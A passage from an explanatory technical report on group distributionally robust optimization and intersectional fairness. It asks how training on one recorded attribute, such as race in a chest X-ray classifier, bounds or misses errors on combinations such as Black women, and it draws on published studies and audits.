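# Robust classifiers trained with one known demographic attribute: performance on combinations of attributes

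## Groups, attributes and training for the worst-off group

Group-robust training aims to raise a classifier's accuracy for the people it serves worst. Most methods require a list of groups in advance and a record of who belongs to each. Developers often have only part of this information. For example, they may know everyone's race but nobody's sex, even though the classifier will serve people who differ in race, sex, age and other attributes. The question is how much training on the one recorded attribute helps groups defined by combinations of attributes.

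A hypothetical classifier sorts chest X-rays into "abnormal" and "healthy". Its developers have each patient's race from the hospital's files, but no record of the patient's sex.

Studies of medical imaging give good reason to worry about a classifier like this. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on three large public X-ray collections and measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the classifier labels as healthy. In the largest collection, the rate was higher for women and for Black and Hispanic patients, and often higher still for patients who belonged to two under-served groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The smallest combinations were not consistently the worst, so rarity alone does not explain the pattern. In *Demographic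 bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer kind of model, which learned from images and text without disease labels. Black women had especially high rates, and the model's gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists who read the same images.

### Attributes, groups and worst-group accuracy

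An attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex or age band, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A group is a set of people, or strictly of examples, defined by attributes or class labels. An intersection is the set of people who share a value on each of two or more attributes, such as Black women. A known group is one whose membership the developers have on record and use in training or in choosing the final model. An unknown subgroup is one whose membership the developers cannot see or do not use. In the X-ray case, Black patients are a known group and Black women are an unknown subgroup.

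The risk of a classifier on a group g, written R(g), is its expected loss on that group, where the loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. The simplest loss, called the "0-1 loss", is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. With this loss, R(g) is the group's error rate. Risk over the whole population is the average of the group risks, weighted by each group's share of the population. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the evaluated groups, which is one minus the largest R(g) under 0-1 loss.

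Here are invented numbers for the X-ray classifier, with two races to keep the table small:

| Group | Patients | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 4,000 | 3,800 | 95% |
| White women | 4,000 | 3,760 | 94% |
| Black men | 1,200 | 1,104 | 92% |
| Black women | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 9,224 | 92.2% |

Average accuracy is 92.2% and worst-group accuracy is 70%. The developers could not make this table themselves, because its rows depend on a data column they do not have.

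Gaps in real data can be much wider. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report results for an ordinary classifier on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. Its average accuracy on a yes-or-no question was 88.6%, but its accuracy on the worst of twelve groups, formed from race, sex and the correct diagnosis, was 41.7%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

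Worst-group accuracy is a limited measure. It depends on which groups are listed, and a longer list may give a lower number. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) points out that a low worst-group risk does not imply that a classifier meets other fairness criteria, such as parity between groups. Worst-group accuracy can also conflict with other measures that matter to a hospital. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on twelve datasets and found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision here is the share of a classifier's positive verdicts, such as "abnormal", that are correct.

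### Why ordinary training neglects small groups

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over the training data:

minimize over h: (1/n) × the sum of the losses of classifier h on the n training examples

This formula has no term for groups. Rare groups contribute little to the average, as *ProME* (2026) notes in restating the problem, so a classifier can score well overall while doing badly on them.

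In the version of CheXpert that Yang and colleagues used for their 2023 benchmark, the largest group has 51,606 of the 167,093 training images and the smallest has 506. Raising accuracy on the largest group by one percentage point would lower the average error by about 0.3 points. Raising accuracy on the smallest group from 0% to 100% would lower it by about the same amount, so the two improvements count about equally under ERM.

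This gets worse when a classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is unreliable in deployment. If most photographs of waterbirds show water behind the bird, a classifier can do well on average by relying on the background. It then misclassifies waterbirds on land, but there are too few of them to lower the average much.

### Group DRO: the objective and the algorithm

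Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum. Others had proposed it for smaller problems before Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worked out how to use it with large neural networks. The objective is:

minimize over h: the maximum of R(g) over all known groups g

For each candidate classifier, find the known group with the highest risk; then pick the classifier for which that highest risk is lowest.

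The long name comes from a more general idea, which is to prepare for the worst of a set of possible future populations. Sagawa and colleagues took this set to be every population that mixes the known groups in any proportions. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the group risks, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst-off group. Minimizing the highest risk over all mixtures is therefore the same as minimizing the risk of the worst-off group.

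That guarantee covers changes in the proportions of Black and white patients, but not changes in the makeup of each group. This limit matters a good deal for intersections of attributes. If the share of women among Black patients rises, for example, changing the proportions of the original race groups can't reproduce the new population, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

To train on this objective directly, one would have to compute every group's risk before each small change to the classifier, which is slow. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a running weight for each known group instead, with the weights summing to one, and repeats these steps:

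1. Draw one of the known groups at random, each with equal chance, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again sum to one.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

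Suppose there are four known groups, ill and healthy patients of each race, and each starts with a weight of 25%. Ill Black patients have a loss of 1.0, the other three groups have a loss of 0.1, and η is 0.01. If the losses stayed constant, the weight of ill Black patients would be about 45% after 100 draws from each group and about 83% after 300. In practice, their loss falls as the classifier improves on them, so their weight stops climbing and another group may become the worst-off.

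Training for the worst-off group gives more weight to groups on which the classifier performs badly, whatever their size. Its run time is within about 5% of that of ordinary training. The developers need race for the training data, but the classifier can then be used on patients whose group is unknown.

For convex losses, which exclude those of neural networks, Sagawa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the gap between the trained model's worst-group loss and the best possible one. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, and it grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of groups. Doubling the number of groups, as adding sex to race would, therefore takes at least four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The bound may overstate the steps needed in practice, but it is one sign that crossing every attribute with every other slows training.

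### Why groups cross the label with an attribute

The worked example had four groups for two races because the usual practice is to form one group for each pair of attribute value and class label. Sagawa and colleagues did this in all their main experiments. One used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour (blond or dark) as the label and sex as the attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A classifier that treats a male face as evidence of dark hair is right about most men, so the risk over all men stays low, and group DRO with only the groups "men" and "women" would do little to correct the errors on blond men. With four groups (blond men, dark-haired men, blond women and dark-haired women), the risk for blond men is measured separately, so group DRO can train to reduce it.

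The label also matters for the X-ray classifier because underdiagnosis is an error on ill patients only. If 90% of the Black patients on file were healthy, a classifier that called all of them healthy would be 90% accurate on Black patients but miss every illness. When the groups are defined by label as well as race, ill Black patients form a known group, and the error rate on that group is the underdiagnosis rate.

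*Change is Hard*, by Yang and colleagues, explains that grouping by the label alone turns the problem into one of rare classes, while grouping by the attribute alone turns it into what the fairness literature calls minimax fairness. From here on, "single-attribute grouping" means grouping by one attribute, usually crossed with the label.

### Why large networks also needed regularization

Sagawa and colleagues first reported that group DRO did no better than ERM when large networks were trained until they fit their training data almost perfectly, rare groups included. They tested both methods on CelebA, Waterbirds (photographs of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, classified by whether one follows from or contradicts the other). The ERM networks had at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group in training, but only 41% to 66% on new data. When the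 training loss is near zero in every group, the largest of those losses is near zero too, so changing the group weights has almost no effect.

Regularization, meaning any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, changed the results. They separately tried a strong penalty on large parameter values and stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new data, in per cent. The penalty did not help the language model they used for MultiNLI.

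| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| ERM, strong penalty | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| ERM, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

Regularization alone made ERM less accurate on the rare group in both image datasets. When a network cannot fit all the training data, ERM loses accuracy on the rare group, while group DRO preserves it. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

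The gains vary with the implementation. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) lists 72.5% for group DRO on Waterbirds, against 57.9% for ERM, which is a smaller improvement.

Even with regularization, models generalize less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds network with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped between training and test by 15.4 points for the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues partly compensated by adding a term to each group's loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, which raised worst-group accuracy by another 5.9 points. Crossing several attributes produces many groups about as small as the one with 56 images.

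### Four things "unseen subgroup" can mean

Papers on this subject use "unseen", "unknown" and "missing" for very different situations, and a method that works in one may be useless in another.

Sometimes an attribute is recorded for only some people, as when a hospital asks all its patients their race and some decline to answer. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. The developers know which groups exist and have confirmed members of each. If the missing answers are random, they can also estimate each group's size from the patients who answered, which limits how the remaining patients could be divided among the groups. If the patients who decline differ from those who answer, the estimate can be wrong.

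The records may instead lack the attribute's column entirely, which is common in practice. Of the five public X-ray collections in the 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, two have sex, age and race. The other three have sex and age but no race, the reverse of the running case. Hospitals that use a classifier often have less demographic data than the researchers who built it. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes imaging workflows where patient demographics may be absent altogether, so strong overall results can hide clinically serious failures. Without the column, researchers have no confirmed members of the group to learn from and cannot estimate its size from the records. Missing columns are sometimes added later. CheXpert had only sex and age when Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used it in 2021, but by 2025 Yang and colleagues also had race for it.

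A third possibility is that the column exists but the developers leave it out of the training objective. They have sex on file but form their groups from race and label, perhaps because they saw no reason to think sex mattered. Such a judgement can go out of date. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the clinically important patient groups changed with new variants and vaccination. An unused column has the same effect on training as a missing one, but the developers can still test on men and women separately. Researchers can therefore simulate a missing column by taking a dataset with complete records, hiding one attribute during development and restoring it for the test. Gourabathina and colleagues did this with CheXpert. Three race categories and two labels gave six known groups, and the test covered all twelve groups of race, sex and label.

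Finally, a combination may have no training examples. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) describe a version of Waterbirds in which the training data include waterbirds on water and landbirds on both backgrounds, but no waterbirds on land. They distinguish this from the usual group DRO problem, where every group is present but some are rare. Whether a classifier can handle the missing combination depends on which other combinations it has seen and on how the attributes together affect the image. *Change is Hard* includes a harder case, in which an attribute value never occurs in training in any combination.

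Single-attribute training mainly concerns data in which a second attribute is missing. If the X-ray data records race but not sex, Black women still count towards the loss, but their results are averaged with Black men's in the groups "ill Black patients" and "healthy Black patients". Group DRO on race may well help Black women, but it may also have no effect on them. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that leaving a group out can, in some cases, make it worse off than under ERM.

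A model can encode a patient's sex even when its developers have no labels for it. In their 2025 study, Yang and colleagues froze the X-ray model, which had been given no demographic labels, and trained a simple linear classifier on its internal features to predict each patient's demographics. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.92 for sex and 0.83 for identifying Black women. A network can therefore treat men and women differently while its developers have no way to check.

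### Labels for training, labels for choosing a model

Developers can use group labels in training and in model selection. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. In model selection, developers compare candidate models with different settings and stopping points on a separate validation set. If they choose the candidate with the best worst-group accuracy, they are using group labels, even if training used none. Many methods known for not needing group labels still use them this way. Gourabathina and colleagues mention Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes and relies on group labels for tuning and early stopping.

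In their 2023 benchmark, Yang and colleagues studied how to choose a model without group labels, comparing several selection rules with an ideal one that always picks the candidate with the best worst-group accuracy. Choosing by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal on average across six datasets, and 30.9 points below it on CheXpert. Choosing by worst-class accuracy reduced these gaps to 1.8 points on average and 0.4 on CheXpert. For the X-ray classifier, worst-class accuracy is the lower of its accuracy on ill patients and its accuracy on healthy ones, so calculating it requires no demographic records. It is a good fallback, but its results are uneven. On CelebA, the gap was 5.0 points, with a wide spread between models. Worst-class accuracy also cannot distinguish between two candidates that find the same share of illnesses, even if one of them misses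 mostly Black women.

Gourabathina and colleagues distinguish three levels of group knowledge. With no group knowledge, the developers have no attributes in training or validation and use worst-class accuracy instead. With partial group knowledge, they know some of the relevant groups and choose the model by worst-group accuracy over those, but the test covers all of the relevant groups. With complete group knowledge, every group in the test is also available when they choose the model. The X-ray developers have partial group knowledge because they have data on race but not sex.

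Jain and colleagues use "partial information" to mean that the validation set has labels for every group and the training set has none. In this report, partial group knowledge means that only some groups have labels. A method that does well in their setting has the full list of groups during validation, which may be when that list matters most.

Jain and colleagues also point out that with no group information the problem has no solution in theory. If a classifier makes any mistakes, the people it gets wrong could form a group of their own, and worst-group accuracy would be zero. Knowing race does not solve this for the X-ray developers, because the missing attribute could in principle match the classifier's errors exactly. Any guarantee about worst-group accuracy therefore requires an assumption about real subgroups. Jain and colleagues answer that the subgroups people care about usually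 have structure, which a list of one classifier's mistakes need not have. Sex clearly has structure and shows in the image, so methods may work in practice without a guarantee.

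## What results on single attributes reveal about their combinations

A low error rate on a known group limits the error rate on any subgroup within it. The subgroup's error rate can be at most the group's error rate divided by the subgroup's share of the group. This limit is useful for large subgroups, but it loosens as the subgroup gets smaller and is worthless once the subgroup's share is no larger than the group's error rate.

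### A group's error rate is an average over its subgroups

Split a known group g into subgroups that do not overlap and together include everyone in it. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for their shares of the group, and R₁, R₂ and so on for their error rates. Then:

R(g) = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

This "mixture identity" holds for every classifier, because each mistake on a member of the group is also a mistake on a member of exactly one subgroup. No error rate is negative, so no single term on the right can be larger than the total. For a subgroup with share w, this means:

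error rate of the subgroup ≤ R(g) / w

Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate among women. A subgroup that makes up half of the women can have an error rate of at most 20%, which it reaches only if the classifier makes no mistakes on the other half. A subgroup that makes up 5% of the women could have an error rate of 100%, because those errors would be only half of the classifier's errors on women.

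The bound no longer limits a subgroup's error rate once the subgroup's share of the group is as small as the group's error rate, here 10%. Jain and colleagues object that the people a classifier gets wrong could form a group of their own. That group would have exactly this share and an error rate of 100%.

In the invented X-ray table, the classifier makes 336 mistakes on 2,000 Black patients, an error rate of 16.8%. Black women are 40% of those patients, so their error rate is at most 16.8 / 0.4 = 42%. Their true error rate is 30%. The developers could calculate the 42% limit without knowing any patient's sex if they had a good estimate of the share of Black patients who are women.

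Even with complete results for each sex as well as each race, the error rate for Black women could be anywhere between 5% and 42%. The table has 480 mistakes on women and 440 on white patients. If all 440 were on white women, the other 40 mistakes on women would be on Black women. At the other extreme, all 336 mistakes on Black patients could be on Black women.

The bound also gives a guarantee for group DRO. If training brings every known group's risk down to r or less, any subgroup that makes up at least a share w of its known group has a risk of at most r/w. Halving the error rate on Black patients to 8.4% would guarantee an improvement for Black women, because their error rate would be at most 21%, below the present 30%. Reducing it only to 14% would not guarantee one, because their error rate could still be as high as 35%.

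When each known group is divided by label, w must be the subgroup's share of the group with that label. For underdiagnosis, w is the share of women among ill Black patients, which may differ from their share among all Black patients.

A model's performance can differ greatly between real subgroups of one demographic group. In their 2025 study of an X-ray model, Yang and colleagues found that underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. A single rate for all women would average out this difference.

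It is much easier to infer results on single attributes from results on combinations. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* that fairness across all combinations guarantees fairness on each attribute. If no combination of race and sex has an error rate above 10%, no race or sex does either, because each group's error rate is a weighted average of the rates for the combinations within it.

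### Equal on each attribute, opposite on the combinations

Many fairness tests ask whether groups have equal rates, which is a different requirement from a low error rate in the worst-off group. Equal rates can reveal even less about combinations. The standard example comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Half of a population is Black and half white, half are men and half women, and race and sex are independent, so each of the four combinations is a quarter of the population. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. Its acceptance rates are:

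| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can show perfect equality when checked by race alone or by sex alone, yet treat groups defined by both unequally. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", and it can happen unintentionally.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, connect the pattern to the court case DeGraffenreid v General Motors. Five Black women sued the company over a seniority system that disadvantaged them. The court would not let them sue specifically as Black women, rather than on behalf of women or of Black people, and the judge was concerned that protected classes would multiply.

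The example is as extreme as the mixture identity allows. Suppose the correct verdict is also a coin flip, unrelated to race and sex. The classifier then wrongly accepts 50% of the men who should be rejected. Black men are half of these men, so their rate can be at most 50 / 0.5 = 100%, and in the example it is 100%. If the rate for men were 5%, no group that makes up half of these men could have a rate above 10%.

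So the example is a stronger reason for caution about equal rates than about group DRO, which lowers the highest risk among the known groups and leaves fewer errors that could fall on one combination. This helps only if group DRO reaches a low risk. On a hard task where the worst known group still has a 30% error rate, a subgroup that makes up 30% of that group could have every member misclassified.

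The coin-flip version also shows why the label matters. Accepting everyone in a combination is wrong half the time, and so is rejecting everyone, so all four combinations have 50% accuracy. The difference between them shows up only in separate counts of false acceptances and false rejections.

Coarse categories within one attribute cause a similar problem. Lee and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to study predictions of reoffending. They first penalized only differences between Caucasian and non-Caucasian defendants. The average predictions for those two categories moved closer together, but differences remained between men and women and among the ethnic groups within "non-Caucasian".

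### Searching for a badly served subgroup

Developers can check every combination of two recorded attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 full combinations, or 59,049 subgroups if some attributes can be left unspecified, as in "women over 60".

Kearns and colleagues studied how hard it is to search such a list without checking every entry, a task they call auditing. They score each subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A classifier passes if no subgroup's score is above a chosen tolerance, γ. In the gerrymandered example, the score for Black men is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125.

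Weighting by size keeps very small subgroups, whose rates are hard to estimate, from dominating the audit. But a subgroup with 2% of the population and a 50-point gap then scores only 0.01. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, object that this kind of definition fails to protect minorities because it allows very unequal treatment of tiny subgroups.

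The main theoretical result of Kearns and colleagues is that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a well-studied problem. Here, this means predicting the classifier's outputs from people's protected attributes alone, at least slightly better than chance, without assuming that any rule predicts them perfectly.

If the classifier treats some subgroup differently, knowing who belongs to it helps to predict the verdicts. In the gerrymandered example, the rule "accepts Black men and nobody else" correctly predicts the verdict for 75% of people, while predictions from race alone or sex alone do no better than chance. Conversely, if a rule based on attributes predicts the verdicts better than chance, the classifier treats the people the rule picks out, or the people it leaves out, differently. When the classifier accepts half the population, a subgroup with score γ gives a rule with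 at least 50% + γ accuracy, and a rule with that accuracy gives a subgroup with a score of at least γ/2.

Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, so auditing is too. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm can audit every possible population in a time that grows only polynomially, even if the subgroups are plain combinations of yes-or-no attributes. (Multicalibration, a related requirement on predicted probabilities, also relies on solving this learning problem.)

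This result concerns worst cases with many attributes, so it does not rule out checking four combinations of race and sex. Kearns and colleagues also point out that ordinary learning methods often succeed on problems that are hard in theory. They used linear regression as a makeshift auditor on a US community crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and found and reduced violations of their criterion.

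However, a makeshift auditor can miss a badly treated subgroup, so finding none doesn't show that none exists, whereas anyone can check a subgroup it does find by computing that subgroup's rate. Hsu and colleagues make this criticism and ask whether assumptions about the data's distribution would help. For attributes with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, they give an efficient method with a guarantee, but only for subgroups made up of everyone on one side of a dividing line through the population's centre. If the line may lie anywhere, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient method can have a useful guarantee.

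All of these audits require the protected attributes. The X-ray developers have no data on sex, so they cannot use these audits to check combinations that include it, even if they have enough computing power.

### When single-attribute gaps multiply

Molina and Loiseau ask when results on single attributes are enough. They measure unfairness by ratios. Take the probability of a verdict for one combination, divide it by the probability of the same verdict for another combination, and take the logarithm, ignoring its sign:

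u = |log( P(verdict | combination a) / P(verdict | combination b) )|

A classifier's intersectional unfairness is the largest u over all verdicts and all pairs of combinations. The unfairness of a single attribute is the largest u over all verdicts and all pairs of that attribute's values. Taking logarithms turns products of ratios into sums of gaps, and the size of a gap is the same whichever group is in the numerator.

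The single-attribute gaps provably add up exactly if the attributes are independent both in the population and among the people who receive each verdict. For example, knowing a person's race must give no information about their sex, either in the whole population or among accepted people. The intersectional unfairness then equals the sum of the largest gap for each attribute, for whichever verdict has the largest sum.

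Suppose women's acceptance rate is 0.8 times men's, and Black people's is 0.8 times white people's. The two gaps are each |log 0.8| = 0.223, and their sum is 0.446, which is |log 0.64|. Black women's acceptance rate is therefore 0.64 times white men's. The reason is Bayes' rule, which under independence gives:

P(accept | Black woman) = P(accept | Black) × P(accept | woman) / P(accept)

With equal numbers in each combination and an overall acceptance rate of 45%, the rates are:

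| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55.6% | 44.4% | 50% |
| Black | 44.4% | 35.6% | 40% |
| Both races | 50% | 40% | 45% |

For a yes-or-no classifier, both verdicts can satisfy the independence condition only if at least one attribute makes no difference to the verdict. Acceptance rates in this table follow the multiplication formula, but applying it to rejections would give white men a rate of 45.5%, when theirs is 44.4%. To see why, let p be the overall acceptance rate, and let p + a and p + b be the acceptance rates for one race and one sex. The formula's acceptance and rejection rates for that combination add up to 1 + ab/(p(1 − p)). The true rates add up to 1, so the formula can be right for both verdicts only if a or b is zero. The 0.64 result needs independence only in the population and among accepted people.

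In the gerrymandered example, race and sex are independent in the population but completely dependent among accepted people, where every man is Black and every woman is white. The single-attribute gaps are zero, but the intersectional gap is infinite. Checking that attributes are independent in the population is therefore not enough to rule out an intersectional gap.

Since the exact conditions almost never hold, Molina and Loiseau also prove a bound for the general case. For any δ between 0 and 1, the intersectional gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than:

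(largest sum of single-attribute gaps) + 2√2 × s\* / √δ

The probability is calculated over a random draw of a verdict, followed by independent draws of two people who received it, whose combinations are then compared. The term s\* measures dependence between the attributes. It is based on the logarithm of the ratio between how common each combination is and how common it would be if the attributes were independent. This logarithm has standard deviation σ in the population and σ_y when the same comparison is made within each verdict. Then s\* = (σ^(2/3) + σ_y^(2/3))^(3/2), which is zero when the independence conditions hold.

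The dependence term grows quickly. At δ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the term multiplies s\* by about 8.9. If the single-attribute gaps sum to 0.446, as above, and s\* is 0.1, the guaranteed ratio falls from 0.64 to about 0.26.

The allowance of δ also means that small minorities can fare badly. If a subgroup makes up at most 5% of the people given each verdict, a random pair has at most a 9.75% chance of including one of its members. A bound that holds for 90% of pairs therefore doesn't limit that subgroup's gap.

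Molina and Loiseau tested their methods on a classifier that predicted poverty, using about 2.5 million records from the 1990 US census and sets of eight protected attributes. Summing the single-attribute gaps came reasonably close to the true intersectional gap on average. The bound was much looser, and they describe their bounds as "not very effective". The sum can also be badly wrong. On artificial data with ten attributes and randomly generated probabilities, it was close to zero even though the combinations differed from one another, because the differences averaged out within each attribute.

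A more basic problem for the X-ray developers is that computing s\*, or the sum, requires a record of every attribute involved, so these methods cannot make up for an attribute that was not recorded. They help when developers have records of many attributes but too few people in each combination to measure it directly.

### Separate effects and true interactions

A classifier can perform worse on a combination of attributes than its results on either attribute alone would suggest. The disadvantages associated with each attribute may add up, or the combination may bring a further disadvantage, which statisticians call an interaction.

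In the X-ray table, the error rate is 5% for white men, 6% for white women and 8% for Black men. The rate for white women is 1 point higher than for white men, and the rate for Black men is 3 points higher, so adding both differences to 5% gives a prediction of 9% for Black women. Their actual rate is 30%, so the interaction is 21 points. Multiplying the ratios instead gives a prediction of 9.6%, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

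Whether two attributes interact often depends on the scale, so anyone who reports an interaction has to name the scale. In the acceptance table above, the ratios multiply exactly, so there is no interaction between Black and female on the logarithmic scale. In percentage points, the acceptance rates for Black people and for women are each 5 points below the average of 45%, so addition predicts 35% for Black women. The rate in the table is 35.6%, so there is a small interaction on this scale.

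Audits often fail to distinguish intersectional bias from the sum of two separate effects, according to *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models judge people with different identities. A common test counts a combination as intersectional bias if its treatment is further from that of a reference than the treatment of either attribute alone. In the paper's example, a model rates a woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman with both shifts is 5 points from the Hindu man, by Pythagoras' theorem. Because 5 is more than either 3 or 4, the test flags her combination, although the two effects have only been added.

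Rahul and colleagues replace this test with an additive baseline. They fit a linear regression with a separate effect for every value of every attribute and no terms for combinations. They add the relevant effects to get a prediction for each combination, and estimate the interaction as the distance between that prediction and the model's average answers. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, they generate comparison data that keep each attribute's own effect but cancel any interactions.

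They first tried both tests on artificial data with 738 combinations and no interactions. The common test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 combinations per dataset, and the additive test flagged 0.09. When they added interactions of a known size, the additive test found 84% of them, while the common test found 32%, even after they had repaired its comparison data. The common test tends to miss an interaction when the two separate effects point in opposite directions and partly cancel, because the combination then stays close to the average.

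Thirteen open language models then rated 10,000 invented Indian personas, described by gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, caste and religion. The common test flagged 7.1% of combinations, or about 52 per model, and the additive test flagged 3.0%, or about 22. Both tests flagged only about 9 of the same combinations per model. Gender identity combined with sexual orientation produced the largest group of interactions in every model. A further experiment changed only two labels in a persona. It confirmed the interaction between gender identity and sexual orientation and, in 12 of the 13 models, revealed one between caste and class that the main test had too few personas to detect.

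The evidence is stronger for the general pattern than for individual combinations. Only about half of the flagged combinations were flagged again in a new sample, and the direction of some effects changed with the wording of the prompt. Rounding answers to a questionnaire's whole-number scale also raised the additive test's false-alarm rate to 20% on artificial datasets. Rahul and colleagues stress that the test does not measure harm, since a patient whose illness a classifier misses is no better off if two separate effects explain the error.

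The choice of remedy depends on whether the effects of race and sex are additive or interact. If they are purely additive, removing both effects also removes the gap for Black women, and developers can work on one attribute at a time. With only race on record, they could remove the race effect, but Black women would still have the disadvantage that all women have. If there is an interaction, correcting each attribute's average may leave most of the gap for Black women. The X-ray developers see error rates of 16.8% for Black patients and 5.5% for white patients, but they cannot tell whether the difference affects all Black patients or mainly the women.

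### Gaps measured in real systems

The best-known study of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial systems that classified people in photographs as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study also found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test images and 86.2% of a second. If half of the darker-skinned people in the second collection were women, a 34.7% error rate on those women would add only about 2.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

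A more recent test concerns software that UK police use to search for faces. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, and trained staff must check every possible match. The detailed results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 images. In one part of the test, the database contained no picture of the person in question, so any match was false. These are the shares of such searches that returned a match at a similarity threshold of 0.8:

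| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| All volunteers | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The 5.5% rate for Black volunteers is the weighted average of 9.9% for the 60 women and 0.4% for the 51 men ((60 × 9.9 + 51 × 0.4) / 111 = 5.5). Women were 54% of the Black volunteers, so given the 5.5% average, their rate could have been at most 10.2%. Their actual rate was close to that maximum, so results near the worst case that the bound allows can occur in practice.

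There is also good evidence of an interaction, at least in percentage points. Among Black volunteers, the rate was 9.5 points higher for women than for men, a statistically significant difference. Among white volunteers, the difference was 0.1 points. Among Asian volunteers, the rate was higher for men, although that could be chance. The overall rates, 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, would be a poor guide to any of the three groups.

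The size of the gap depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.9 the software made no false matches, while at 0.7 the false match rate was 71.6% for Black women and 26.8% for Black men. But at 0.9 the software also missed some people who were in the database, finding 90.1% of Black women and 83.0% of Black men. The difference between the sexes narrowly missed statistical significance, but Black men had the lowest rate of all six combinations. The worst-off combination can therefore depend on the kind of error.

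The Home Office responded by buying a replacement algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation. The police reissued their existing training and guidance.

A race gap can also disappear from the overall figures while persisting for one sex. In *Intersectional Divergence*, Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025) trained models on COMPAS to predict a numerical risk score. The difference in average error between racial groups was near zero overall but clear among women. In an income dataset, the racial difference was larger among men.

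*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* makes a similar comparison in medicine using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model diagnosed 286 published cases in which the patient was described as male or female and as a member of one of four racial or ethnic groups. With simple prompts, there were ten significant demographic differences, six of which were by race among female patients when the models saw the images. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced no significant differences. The number of significant differences is a weak measure of their size, but an audit by race alone would have averaged the results for these women with those for men.

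## Whether training on known groups can harm an omitted group

The mixture bound limits how badly a subgroup of a known group can fare, but it doesn't show whether the subgroup will fare better or worse than under ordinary training (ERM). Gourabathina and colleagues prove that group DRO can leave a group worse off than ERM would if the objective omits that group. In the X-ray example, this could happen to Asian patients if the developers listed only Black and white patients. The result doesn't apply directly to Black women, who count as Black patients even when nobody records their sex. Group DRO can still harm them, but the argument is different and the mixture bound limits the harm.

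### The proposition and its premises

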